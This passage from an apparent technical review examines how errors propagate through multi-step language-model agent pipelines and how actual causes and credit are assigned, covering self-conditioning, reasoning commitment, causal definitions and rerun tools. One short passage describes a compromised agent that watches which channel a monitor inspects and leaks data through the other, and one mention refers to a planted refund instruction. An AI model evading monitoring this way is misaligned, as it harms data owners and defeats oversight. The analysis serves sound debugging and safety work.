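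Larger models were more accurate with long histories. Those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they too lost accuracy as it filled with errors. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason in writing before answering did not show this effect, and stayed equally accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer to those answers, and the set-up removed the reasoning of earlier turns from the history, so each turn was closer to a fresh start. Showing models without this training only the most recent turns helped for a similar reason. Prompting models to recheck earlier work had mixed results, partly because they made mistakes while rechecking.

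The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of agents on three benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% resembled self-conditioning, but did not intervene on those runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of repeated runs by the same model on the same task. After a tool call that departed from the usual course, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too. Task difficulty can't explain this difference because the runs shared the same task, but an unusual tool result in one run could still have caused both departures.

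The same paper models a run as moving between a clean state, a contaminated state and irreversible failure, and finds that long-run survival depends mainly on how often the agent detects and repairs its errors. An example with invented numbers, leaving out irreversible failure, shows why. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps when its history is clean and on 10% when its history is contaminated by an uncorrected error. If the agent has a 1% chance of repairing the damage at each step, half of a long run is contaminated and the agent errs on 5.5% of steps overall. If the chance of repair is 19%, only 5% of the run is contaminated and the agent errs on about 1.5% of steps.

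An uncorrected error can be hard to see at the end of a run. In 84.1% of the software-engineering and computer-use failures that Rahman and colleagues studied, the final step looked correct on its own.

### Which later steps an error reaches

An earlier error affects some later steps much more than others. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had the small model Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records without writing out its reasoning. For each record, the model had to continue a count, add two numbers, and say whether the record duplicated an earlier one. Serval scored the three parts separately.

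The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps, and errors in the sums showed no clear trend. Errors in spotting duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second. They rose even when Serval looked only at steps with no earlier error of any kind, though only five late errors remained on each of the two machines used. Some of the later duplicates were harder to spot because the original record was further back. So a rise in errors late in a run is by itself poor evidence that early errors caused it.

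Serval then changed one count in the model's own output, at about step 100, to ten more than the true value. Sixteen to twenty steps later, the count was still exactly ten too high in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true value came before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. The model had never miscounted without this intervention, but a single wrong count could last indefinitely. This makes sense because each count depends on the previous answer, while each sum depends only on the current record. The instructions had also told the model to continue from its previous count.

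An earlier step can cause an error in a later one without containing an error itself. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the count failed in all 20 runs, while the sums were affected much less, if at all. In a shorter follow-up with the same text, a single reminder after the first wrong count did not reliably correct it. Of the 15 runs that needed the reminder, five never recovered and four recovered but later failed again. Correcting an earlier step once may not be enough if whatever disturbed it is still there. These results come from one small model on one artificial task, so the rates will not transfer to other pipelines.

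### When the answer is already settled

Sometimes an early step influences the outcome so strongly that later steps have little effect on it. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found this within the written reasoning of single models, treating each sentence as a step. They cut the reasoning off after every sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability pᵢ of its preferred answer after sentence i. The "commitment boundary" is the sentence with the largest rise, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

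For gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer tended to settle at one sentence rather than gradually. On average across the models and tasks, the answer settled around the middle of the reasoning. Gemma 4 usually settled after 13–23% of its reasoning and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The models often continued to question and recheck the answer after it had settled.

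Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers up to the boundary and removed everything after it, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary and left the earlier text intact, it stayed the same in 95%. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%.

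The study calls the reasoning after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. That seems too strong, since changing half of the later numbers altered more than a quarter of the answers. A recheck that finds no error leaves the answer unchanged, just as the refund checker leaves the outcome unchanged when it passes a harmless action, but either could change the result in another run. The study also included only cases in which reasoning had made the model much more confident, so its percentages do not describe reasoning in general.

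### Through the record and through the world

Agents that use tools change external state, such as databases, as well as the text that later steps read. A wrong database entry remains even if someone deletes every mention of it from the agent's history. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the database and the history in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They stopped an agent just after it had changed a database, then independently set whether the change was present and whether the tool's reply reported success or failure. Either GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continued from that point. The table gives the share of tasks the two models completed.

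| Database | Reply reports failure | Reply reports success |
|---|---|---|
| change absent | 45% | 28% |
| change present | 38% | 49% |

When the database change is absent and the reply correctly reports failure, the completion rate is 45%. Altering only the reply lowers it by 17 points, and altering only the database lowers it by 7. Altering both, as an ordinary successful step does, raises it to 49%. As in the pipeline with the more careful checker, the separate effects of the two routes don't add up to the total effect.

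The models' next actions partly show why. When the step had added a row to the database but the reply reported failure, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again about half of the time. The failure message also explicitly stated that no data had changed, so its wording may account for some of the difference. The reply's effect depended on the database in the same direction, and was statistically significant at the study's threshold, for six of the eight models that Pakhomov and colleagues tested.

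In another experiment, an agent had stored a wrong value partway through a task. The next model got 66% of the upcoming values right when a note with the correct value was added, compared with 51% when an empty note of the same length was added. Rewriting the history to show the agent storing the correct value, while the wrong one remained in storage, lowered the share from 50% to 44%. A history without mistakes helped in the running-total task, where the model had only the history to work from, but it can reduce accuracy when the effects of a mistake remain outside the history.

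### Effects through other agents

With several agents acting in turn, one can ask how much of an action's effect passes through the decisions of the others. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, study a simulated hospital in which an AI system recommends treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician can override them. Suppose the treatment fails, and a different recommendation would have saved the patient. The other treatment may have been better, or it may merely have prompted the clinician to act differently. (Whether the clinician's free choice relieves the AI's designers of blame is a separate matter.)

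Their measure, the agent-specific effect, compares three versions of the run:

1. The AI recommends the alternative treatment, and everyone responds as they naturally would.
2. The AI makes its original recommendation, and the run goes as it did.
3. The AI makes its original recommendation, but the clinician takes the actions from version 1, while the AI's later actions come from version 2.

The effect through the clinician is the outcome in version 3 minus the outcome in version 2. Pearl's method, which switches off selected routes and compares only two versions, can miss this effect. For example, a clinician might ignore the recommendations and take over whenever the patient is in a critical condition. A different first treatment might change whether the patient becomes critical, and therefore what the clinician does later. Switching off the treatment's own effect on the patient also removes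 this influence on the clinician.

In the simulation, AI actions often had large effects through the clinician. Triantafyllou and colleagues selected alternative AI actions that would very probably have turned a failed run into a success, with a total effect above 0.8. Even with a fairly trusting clinician, close to 40% of these actions had an effect above 0.75 through the clinician alone.

Version 3, however, can give strange results because it holds a step's decisions fixed rather than the way it makes them. In the original refund pipeline, the effect of a flawed plan through the acting step alone is 70 points, twice the total effect. In this calculation, the acting step takes the actions that follow a flawed plan, but the checker repeats the decisions it made after a sound one. After a sound plan, the checker let nearly everything through because nearly everything was harmless, so repeating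 those decisions raises the chance of harm from 5% to 75%.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) splits the total effect into a part that passes through all later decisions and a part that passes through the environment. In one simulated failure, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation. Giving drugs that raise blood pressure instead would have led to success with probability 0.82. If the clinician and the AI made the later decisions they would have made after the drugs, but the patient's body still responded to the original treatment, the probability of success would be 0.374. This is the part due to later decisions. Letting the body respond to the drugs as well adds the remaining 0.446. The order of these two changes matters for the same reason as in Pearl's theorem,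 which this result extends.

Because these numbers concern a particular run, they depend on the choice of structural equations. Both papers assume that one can rank the possible values of each variable so that a higher noise term never gives a lower-ranked value. The original equation for the acting step in the refund pipeline satisfies this condition, but the alternative equation violates it because high noise makes the action harmful after a sound plan and harmless after a flawed one. Triantafyllou and colleagues tested their method on a simulation whose true equations they knew and found that assuming the wrong ranking could make the estimates much less accurate. Moves on a small map are fairly easy to rank, but the right ranking of a language model's possible messages is hard to determine.

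The 2024 paper also includes an experiment in which a language model acted as a planner, telling two trained agents which objects to collect and where to deliver them. The researchers forced one agent to pick up a green object when the planner had asked for a pink one, and the planner responded by sending that agent to the green delivery point. The researchers then took the part of the effect due to later decisions and divided it among the agents using Shapley values, which average each agent's added effect over all orders of adding them. The agent that carried the object received all of it. The planner received none, although it had changed its instructions, because it could not act on the environment itself. Under this method, an agent that works only by instructing others always scores zero, however much the others depend on its instructions.

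## But-for causes and actual causes in a single run

A step is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Courts use this test to decide whether someone's conduct caused an injury, and engineers use a version of it when they ask whether correcting one step would have made a failed run succeed. *Who Broke the System?* (2026), a paper on failures in groups of language-model agents, defines the decisive step as the earliest one that, if corrected, would have led to success.

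In the refund run where all three steps went wrong, the harmful action and the checker's miss are both but-for causes, since changing either one would have stopped the refund. The flawed plan is probably one too, because the chance that the harm would still have happened without it is at most 12.5%. This run has two or three but-for causes, and the but-for test does not rank them.

### Two sufficient causes, or a backup

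Suppose the company uses two checkers, and a refund goes out if either approves it. Both approve a bad one. Neither approval is a but-for cause, because the other would have been enough, yet the refund went out because the checkers approved it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the example of a forest fire that starts after lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. The lightning and the match are both but-for causes if the wood is so wet that the fire needs both, but neither is a but-for cause if each could have burned down the forest alone.

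The test also fails when a backup would have produced the outcome anyway. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Her throw caused the shattering, but without it Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. Philosophers call this preemption. In a pipeline, the backup might be a script that runs every night and pays any refund request that is still open. If the acting step has already ordered payment of a bad refund, the script skips it. The acting step is then not a but-for cause of the payment, even though it ordered the payment, because the script would otherwise have paid the refund that night.

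One can also apply the but-for test to sets of events. This works for the two checkers, whose approvals together are a but-for cause. It gives the wrong answer for the bottle, because the smallest set that passes the test contains both throws, even though Billy's rock hit nothing.

The philosopher David Lewis, whose work from 1973 is the basis for most later counterfactual definitions, dealt with backups by counting one event as a cause of another if a chain of events connects them and each depends on the one before. Suppose the acting step's payment order waits in a queue until morning. Once the nightly script has run without paying anything, the refund depends on the queued order, and the order depends on the acting step, so the acting step is a cause. No such chain connects Suzy's throw to the bottle shattering. Billy's rock is on its way until the bottle shatters, so removing Suzy's rock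 from the air at any point would not have saved the bottle.

### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition in 2001 that handles both kinds of case, and revised it in 2005. Recent work, such as *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), still uses Halpern's simpler 2015 version. This version applies the but-for test while holding some other facts of the run, called the contingency, as they actually were.

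Let M be the equations and u the values of the noise terms in this run. Let X be one variable or several. Then X = x is an actual cause of the outcome φ if three conditions hold:

1. X = x and φ both happened. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ.
2. There is a set W of other variables, with actual values w, and an alternative value x′, such that the outcome disappears when X changes to x′ and W stays at w. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
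3. X is minimal, so no smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The symbol ⊨ means that the statement on its right is true in the run, the square brackets contain interventions, and ¬ means "not". W can be empty, so a single but-for cause is always also an actual cause. The minimality condition keeps irrelevant extras out of a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

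If we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, the bottle survives when Suzy does not throw, so her throw is a cause of its breaking. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whether or not he throws, and holding any fact of the run fixed does not change that. Likewise, if we hold fixed that the nightly script paid nothing, there is no refund without the acting step, so that step is a cause of the refund.

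With the two checkers, by contrast, changing one approval makes no difference if the other stays as it was, so only the two approvals together are a cause. Halpern calls each approval "part of a cause" and notes that people often mean such parts when they talk about causes in everyday conversation.

The earlier versions also let an analyst hold variables at values they never had. Suppose A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C kills the prisoner with another gun. Under the 2001 version, A's loading is a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if B had fired and C had not. For the same reason, a flawed plan could count as a cause of harm even if no later step carried it out. The 2015 version excludes both because it lets the analyst hold variables only at their actual values.

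The verdict also depends on which variables the model contains. If it includes only the two throws and the state of the bottle, its equations are the same as those of the forest fire, and Suzy and Billy get the same verdict. Distinguishing them requires a variable for whose rock hit. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2018), Halpern welcomes this dependence because it turns a dispute about causes into a dispute about which model represents the world better. For a pipeline, the log must therefore show which call paid a refund as well as the fact that it went out.

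Finding a suitable contingency can take a lot of computation, since 30 other variables form more than a billion sets to try. Halpern proves that even deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large model.

### Normality

The second condition lets an analyst hold an action fixed in a situation where nobody would have taken it. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives. If we hold the poisoning fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival. But without the antidote, the assassin would not have added the poison, and the victim would have survived anyway.

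In response, Halpern ranks situations by how normal they are, following earlier work with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. A contingency counts only if the situation it creates is at least as normal as what actually happened. A world in which this assassin poisons coffee without an antidote contradicts the story, so it is arguably too abnormal to use, and the antidote is no longer a cause.

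The normality ranking can also rule out an unwanted cause that appears only under some choices of variables. Suppose a router sends a request to one of two identical models, and either would have issued the same bad refund. The router's choice is not a cause if a single variable records which model handled the request. It becomes a cause if each model has its own variable, because one can then suppose that the router chose the second model while holding fixed that this model did nothing. Halpern discusses the same problem with a train that can take either of two tracks to the same station. The ranking rules out this cause because a model that does nothing after receiving a request is less normal than one that responds.

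However, the same reasoning seems to undermine the verdict on Suzy, which relied on a world where Billy throws accurately, nothing gets in the way, and the rock still misses. Someone has to judge that this world is normal enough and the poisoned coffee is not, and the equations alone do not determine that judgment.

### Two poisonings

Triantafyllou and colleagues (2022) look for a definition of actual causes that fits agents who act in turn and react to one another. They give each agent an "information state", which contains everything its policy depends on when it acts. For a language-model step, this is the text in its context. They use two hypothetical poisonings to argue that the information state matters.

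In one example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and takes each one unless the water is already poisoned. The assassin poisons the water at the first chance, does nothing at the second, and the victim dies. Removing the first dose alone would not have saved the victim, because the assassin would then have used the second chance. Preventing the death requires removing the first dose and also making the assassin refrain at the second chance. The but-for cause is therefore poisoning the water at the first chance together with *not* poisoning it at the second.

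It is odd to count a decision not to poison someone as part of the cause of their death by poisoning. Triantafyllou and colleagues trace the problem to a change in what the assassin sees. In the actual run, the assassin refrained because the water was already poisoned. Saving the victim would have required the assassin to refrain when the water was clean, a situation that never arose. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition avoids the problem by treating the later restraint as the contingency, so the first dose alone is the cause.

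In the other case, a bodyguard puts an antidote into either the victim's water or wine. The antidote works only if it is in the same drink as the poison. The assassin watches and then poisons the other drink. The bodyguard puts the antidote into the water, so the assassin poisons the wine and the victim dies.

Of the two choices, only the assassin's is a but-for cause. Poison in the water would have done no harm, but if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water instead. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition also counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause, because the victim survives if the antidote moves to the wine while the poison stays there. Lewis's chain gives the same result, since the death depended on the poison being in the wine, which depended on the antidote being in the water.

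Suppose a monitoring step inspects either outgoing emails or file uploads, and a compromised agent sees which one it inspects and leaks data through the other. Calling the monitor's choice a cause of the leak would suggest inspecting the other channel next time, but the agent would again leak through the uninspected one. The useful changes are to inspect both channels or hide the choice from the agent.

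Triantafyllou and colleagues object that the bodyguard had no control over whether the victim died, but the better reason to exclude the bodyguard's choice is that it is redundant. Changing the assassin's choice alone would have saved the victim, whereas no single change would have been enough in the story with two chances to poison the water. Lack of control cannot be the whole reason, because the first dose in that story also made no difference to whether the victim died, and they accept it as a cause.

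Taking normality into account doesn't help here. Given what the assassin wants and can see, a world with the poison and the antidote in the same drink is less normal than the actual one. Excluding such worlds stops the bodyguard's choice from being a cause, but it also leaves the death with no cause at all, because those are the only worlds in which a different choice by the assassin saves the victim.

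### Splitting a but-for cause

Triantafyllou and colleagues turn these objections into two requirements. "Counterfactual eligibility" allows an action to be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in both the actual and alternative runs. "Actual cause-witness minimality" requires the cause and the contingency together to contain no unnecessary actions. The but-for definition can violate the eligibility requirement, and the modified Halpern-Pearl definition can violate both.

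Their own definition starts from a but-for cause, meaning a minimal set of actions whose change would have prevented the outcome, and splits it in two. Let A be the proposed cause, W the contingency, and a′ and w′ the values they take in the alternative run. A is an actual cause under the contingency W = w′ if:

1. A and W together are a but-for cause, with a′ and w′ as the values that prevent the outcome.
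2. For every action in A, the agent has the same information in the alternative run as in the actual run.
3. For every action in W, the agent has different information in the two runs.

The actions in W may take values that never occurred, which Halpern's definition does not allow. Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that the causes should be constrained by what actually happened, but that the contingency need not be. The table compares the results, using the version of the but-for test that allows sets of events.

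| Case | But-for | Modified Halpern-Pearl | 2022 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| two checkers, either approval enough | both approvals together | both approvals together | both approvals together |
| assassin with two chances | first dose together with later restraint | first dose | first dose |
| assassin who watches the bodyguard | assassin's choice | assassin's choice and, separately, bodyguard's choice | assassin's choice |
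| Suzy and Billy | both throws together | Suzy's throw | both throws together |

The last row shows a weakness in the 2022 definition, which allows only actions in the contingency and so cannot hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit. Since neither child reacts to the other's throw, both throws end up in the cause. The same would happen if two parallel workers submitted the same bad refund and the database accepted the first and rejected the second as a duplicate. The definition handles a backup that stands down after seeing what an earlier step did, but handling one that acts anyway and arrives too late requires facts about the environment as well as the agents' actions.

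In a language-model pipeline where every step reads the full text of everything before it, the eligibility requirement also limits each cause to a single step, the earliest one changed. Changing that step changes the information of all the later ones, so any later step in a but-for cause must move to the contingency. Joint causes are possible only among steps that do not read each other's output, such as two checkers working in parallel. This result suits a search for where a failure began, but it depends on treating any difference in the text as a difference in information, so that even a changed comma in the plan would make the acting step ineligible.

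### The Goofspiel experiment

Triantafyllou and colleagues used a team version of the card game Goofspiel to test how often the definitions differ. Two teams of two play, and each player starts with cards numbered 1 to N. In every round a prize card appears, all four players reveal a card at once, and the team with the higher total wins points equal to the prize. The two agents on one team followed simple fixed rules, and their opponents chose partly at random. Each agent's information state contained only its remaining hand, the current prize and whether its team was ahead.

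For each N from 4 to 8, the researchers took 50 games that the agents had failed to win, for a total of 250. They then tried alternative plays to find the causes of each failure under each definition. They considered only causes and contingencies that together contained at most four actions.

The outcome of even a short game can have many causes. In one five-round game, every player matched the prize in every round, and the game ended in a 0–0 draw. The 2022 definition gave 19 combinations of cause, alternative play and contingency, each a minimal way the agents could have won. Under both older definitions, one joint cause of the draw was the first agent's cards in rounds two and three together with the second agent's card in round four. But if the first agent had played a different card in round two, it would have had a different hand in round three. Under the 2022 definition, the round-three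 card is therefore part of the contingency, and the other two cards are the cause.

Such differences were common. With N = 6, the agents played 12 cards per game. Judged by the eligibility requirement, in at least half of the games the modified Halpern-Pearl definition wrongly included two or more of those cards in causes, and the but-for definition wrongly included three or more. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition also usually gave 13 or more causes per game, and in most games at least four of them broke the minimality requirement.

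In the most affected games, correcting these violations changed the two agents' degrees of responsibility, which run from 0 to 1, by a combined 50% to 112%, depending on the method used to calculate them. The highest possible combined change is 200%. These figures are maximums, so they don't show the effect on a typical game. The standard method, which uses only the cause that gives an agent the highest score, was the most sensitive to eligibility violations, but correcting minimality violations changed its results in only one of the 250 games.

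The experiment shows that the choice of definition matters in a fairly simple game, but it does not show which definition is right. The researchers counted violations of requirements they had proposed themselves, and they had no independent judgement of the causes for comparison. They also knew every policy and every noise term, and could try all the alternatives. A language-model pipeline has far more possible actions at each step, and its operators rarely know what the same noise would have produced in another context.

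### Definitions that do not start from examples

Halpern concedes that no one can convincingly prove a definition of actual cause right, only show that it is useful. The usual method is to find an example where a definition gives a counterintuitive answer, then change the definition to fit. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) objects that there are "too many examples and even more intuitions" for this to produce agreement. The objection also applies to the 2022 definition, since its two requirements come from two stories.

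Beckers starts instead from the idea that a cause is a necessary element of a set of events that was sufficient for the outcome. Combining six ways of defining "sufficient" with two ways of defining "necessary" gives twelve definitions. One is equivalent to the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, which gives that definition a justification beyond its fit with examples. The 2001 and 2005 Halpern-Pearl definitions match none of the twelve. Beckers still prefers a different one of the twelve, because it handles Halpern and Pearl's own examples better and treats similar cases more consistently.

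In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) argues that causal claims help people communicate and learn which variables influence which, and bases a definition of actual causation on that purpose. In a nondeterministic model, an equation may allow several values for the same inputs. To find the causes of an outcome, one simplifies the model by removing arrows from its causal graph under strict rules and replacing the missing influence with uncertainty. An event is a cause if, in some model simplified this way, the outcome might have been different without it.

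The rules allow us to remove the influence of Billy's hit on the bottle. The bottle then shatters if Suzy's rock hits it, and otherwise may or may not shatter. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle might have survived, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because no permitted simplification makes the shattering depend on it.

This definition gives the same answers as the 2022 definition in both poisoning cases. In the case with two chances to poison the water, the influence of the second chance can be removed, which makes the first dose a cause. In the case of the watchful assassin, no simplification allowed by the rules makes the death depend on the bodyguard's choice, so that choice is not a cause. Beckers did not derive the definition from intuitions about such cases, so the agreement gives the 2022 verdicts some independent support.

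### Actual causes under random policies

Nondeterministic causal models seem well suited to language models because they do not assume that hidden noise settles what a step would have done in another context. Beckers gives the example of a patient who does not recover after the usual treatment, where the alternative also works only sometimes. The patient might have recovered with the alternative, but the model does not specify whether they would have.

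For the refund pipeline, however, "might" is too weak. Whether a plan is flawed or sound, it counts as a cause of any harm that follows, because the action might have been harmless after the other kind of plan. A nondeterministic model includes both possibilities but not their probabilities, even if one is 90% and the other 20%. Because a language model gives some probability to a very wide range of outputs, almost any step that influences a later one could qualify as a cause. Beckers plans to extend the account to probabilities.

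Another approach compares probabilities directly. In an example from *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025), the lowest probability of reaching the effect through a candidate state is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.345. The highest probability in the counterfactual world without that state is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which is smaller, so the state passes the test. Comparing the lowest value with the highest guards against uncertainty about how the system behaves. But a comparison of probabilities can still accept something that made the outcome more likely without helping to produce it, as with the gunman whose bullet missed the vase.

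*Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) argues that structural equations, even with Beckers's extension, cannot easily express everything needed to describe actions that change the world over time. The alternative is a logic that describes when each action is possible and what it changes. Karimian, Khan and Lespérance use such a logic in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* to trace causes backwards through a run. The direct cause is the action that made the outcome true for good. Earlier actions are causes if they made a later cause possible or created the conditions it needed to have its effect.

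In Karimian and colleagues' version of the bottle story, Suzy needs two throws to break the bottle and Billy needs one. Suzy picks up stones, then throws once while Billy picks up a stone. Both do something else for a moment, and then both throw. Tracing back from the broken bottle leads to the final throws, then skips the pause and leads to the moment of Suzy's first throw, then to the moment she picked up the stones. Karimian and colleagues then narrow each moment down to the smallest sets of moves that were enough, so whatever Billy was doing while Suzy picked up her stones does not count.

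On their account, doing nothing is never an actual cause. They classify failures to act under "strategic" responsibility, which depends on what an agent could have prevented. Suppose the refund checker misses the same actions under two designs. Its approval is a cause of the harm if money moves only after it approves an action, but its silence is not a cause if money moves unless it objects. A but-for test treats the two designs alike, which is more useful for deciding whether to improve the checker.

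*Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes a continuing cycle of proposed definitions of actual cause and counterexamples to them, and notes that some researchers now argue for several notions instead of one. The dispute also reaches beyond structural equations, since *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) extends the Halpern-Pearl definition to any framework that defines counterfactuals.

Unknown noise would remain a problem even with an agreed definition. In *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) replace the exhaustive search of the Goofspiel experiment with a search that focuses on promising alternatives. When they do not know the noise terms, they draw many sets of values consistent with the observed run, find the causes under each set and average the agents' degrees of responsibility.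 In tests on three card games, their search almost always did better than simpler ones given the same amount of computation. But when too little about the noise could be inferred from the run, the estimates of responsibility could be poor even with unlimited computation.

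## Rerunning a pipeline from a chosen step

An investigator who does not know the noise terms of a run can still restore the pipeline to an earlier step and run it again with new ones. Shah's tool, Causal Agent Replay, does this by resampling. To test a step, it keeps everything before that step as it was, draws the step again from the same policy in the same context, and lets the agent continue to the end. It repeats this many times and counts how often the outcome is bad. (The tool can also force a particular action, change a tool's reply, edit the history, or hand the rest of the run to another model.)

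In the refund run where all three steps went wrong, resampling gives these results:

| Step redrawn | What stays as it was | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| plan | customer's message | 12% |
| action | message and flawed plan | 40% |
| check | message, flawed plan and harmful action | 50% |

Redrawing the plan restarts the whole pipeline, so harm occurs at its overall rate. Redrawing a later step keeps any earlier mistakes. The original run ended in harm, so its chance of harm counts as 100%. Redrawing the plan and the two later steps lowers that chance by 88, 60 and 50 percentage points, respectively.

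### Why early steps look important

An early step gets credit for the effect of redrawing every step after it, so the plan may not matter most, even though it seems to on these figures. Suppose the pipeline began by greeting the customer, and the greeting had no effect on anything. Redrawing the greeting would also lower the chance of harm by 88 points, because the pipeline would then draw a new plan, a new action and a new check as well.

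Shah's solution is to look for the "point of commitment", the latest step at which a redraw still makes a statistically clear difference. After that step, the outcome is settled. In Shah's case of the planted refund instruction, redrawing the agent's decision can save the run, but redrawing the tool call that follows from it cannot, so the rule picks the decision. The rule also found the right step in a simulated three-step pipeline whose outcome Shah had made depend on the middle one. (For failures that need two steps to go wrong together, the tool has a separate method based on Shapley values.)

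In the refund run, the rule picks the check, because a new check would stop the refund half of the time. The check was the last chance to prevent the harm, but the rule picks it in every harmful run of this pipeline, whether the plan was flawed or sound, so a developer cannot use the rule to decide when to look at the planner. The result can also depend on the number of reruns. If the checker missed 95% of harmful actions, there would be a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that 20 reruns of the check all ended in harm, in which case the rule would pick the action instead.

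Comparing neighbouring steps is more informative. In this run, the plan raised the chance of harm by 28 points, from 12% to 40%. The action added 10 points and the check added 50, while an irrelevant greeting would have added none. In reinforcement learning, this change is usually called the step's advantage, which is the expected outcome after the step minus the expected outcome just before it.

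### When a rerun is valid

A rerun gives the right probabilities only if it starts from the same state as the original run did. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, make this requirement precise. The trace is the state at a given step if, for every message a that one wants to test there,

P(what follows | do(message = a), recorded trace) = P(what follows | do(message = a), complete state)

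The complete state includes everything that affects what follows, whether or not anyone recorded it. Each part of a system falls under one of three headings:

- *Recorded*: the trace contains the tool replies, memory contents and routing decisions that matter, and the rerun restores them.
- *Resampled*: the rerun draws a random component again from its correct distribution. This makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.
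- *Hidden*: something that affects the rest of the run is neither recorded nor resampled. The rerun then has no guarantee of being right.

Chen and colleagues assume a system has hidden state unless someone can show otherwise. Their own pipelines solve mathematics problems and have no hidden state, because each agent reads only the problem, some fixed instructions and the earlier messages. A pipeline that issues refunds might have it. If the original run has already paid the customer and the rerun reads the live order database, the step that issues refunds may find the order closed and do nothing. The harmful refund would then look easy to avoid, even though the rerun avoided it because the original run had already paid.

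Software tasks are easier to restore because they can run in containers, which are isolated copies of a computer's environment. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) started a fresh container for each rerun, repeated every command up to the chosen step, and then had either the same model or a different one continue. Of 11,702 repeated commands, 99.99% finished with the same status code as before.

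These experiments also show why an old log cannot replace a rerun. When a different model took over early, its first action differed from the logged one in about three quarters of cases, and at most 8% of the later logged states still applied. Gonuguntla also tried to predict each rerun's result from how the new model had done on the same task from the start. These predictions were wrong in all five cases where either the prediction or the rerun was a success. Because there were only five such cases, and these small models solved at most 3% of tasks in their original runs, the finding is weak evidence of how often such predictions fail in general.

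### What deleting an agent measures

Another way to test a step is to delete its message and see how the rest of the pipeline performs. Chen and colleagues prove that this measures something other than the value of the message.

Consider all the prompts that a later agent could never receive if an earlier agent's message were empty. With the earlier agent deleted, the chance of such a prompt is zero. With the agent present, and its words copied into the later prompt, every non-empty message produces such a prompt. The two distributions of prompts therefore differ by at least the probability that the agent writes something, which is close to 1. (The measure of difference here is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.)

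The effect on the outcome is

bias = expected outcome with the agent present − expected outcome with the agent deleted

This bias is at most the distance between the two distributions times the gap between the best and worst expected outcomes across prompts. It can be zero, for example if the later agents do equally well with or without the message. More reruns cannot shrink it, because it is a difference between two true averages, not a sampling error.

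Suppose the acting step took a harmful action in 60% of runs when it had no plan, so that the chance of harm was 30%. Compared with deleting the plan, a flawed plan adds 10 points of harm (40 − 30) and a sound plan removes 25 (5 − 30). Compared with the plans the planner normally writes, the flawed plan adds 28 points and the sound one removes 7. Using deletion as the baseline shifts both figures by 18 points, so it still ranks the two plans correctly. However, it makes the flawed plan look much less harmful compared with errors at other steps, where the shift will be different.

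To measure the bias in practice, Chen and colleagues deleted the first agent's message on 150 mathematics problems. They selected 52 where the choice of message strongly affected later answers and some messages did better than others. On these, the bias averaged 0.20 in absolute value, where a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. It went in both directions, so the signed average was only +0.02. Some of the 0.20 must be sampling noise, since each estimate came from few reruns. Deleting an agent is still a sensible way to find out whether the pipeline needs it.

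### How precisely reruns measure a step

Chen and colleagues' method, C3 (credit assignment by counterfactual continuation), replaces messages instead of deleting them. At a chosen step, it samples several alternative messages from the same policy and reruns the rest of the pipeline a few times from each. A message's credit is its average outcome minus the average outcome of the other alternatives. If the trace is the state, this credit is an unbiased estimate of the message's advantage.

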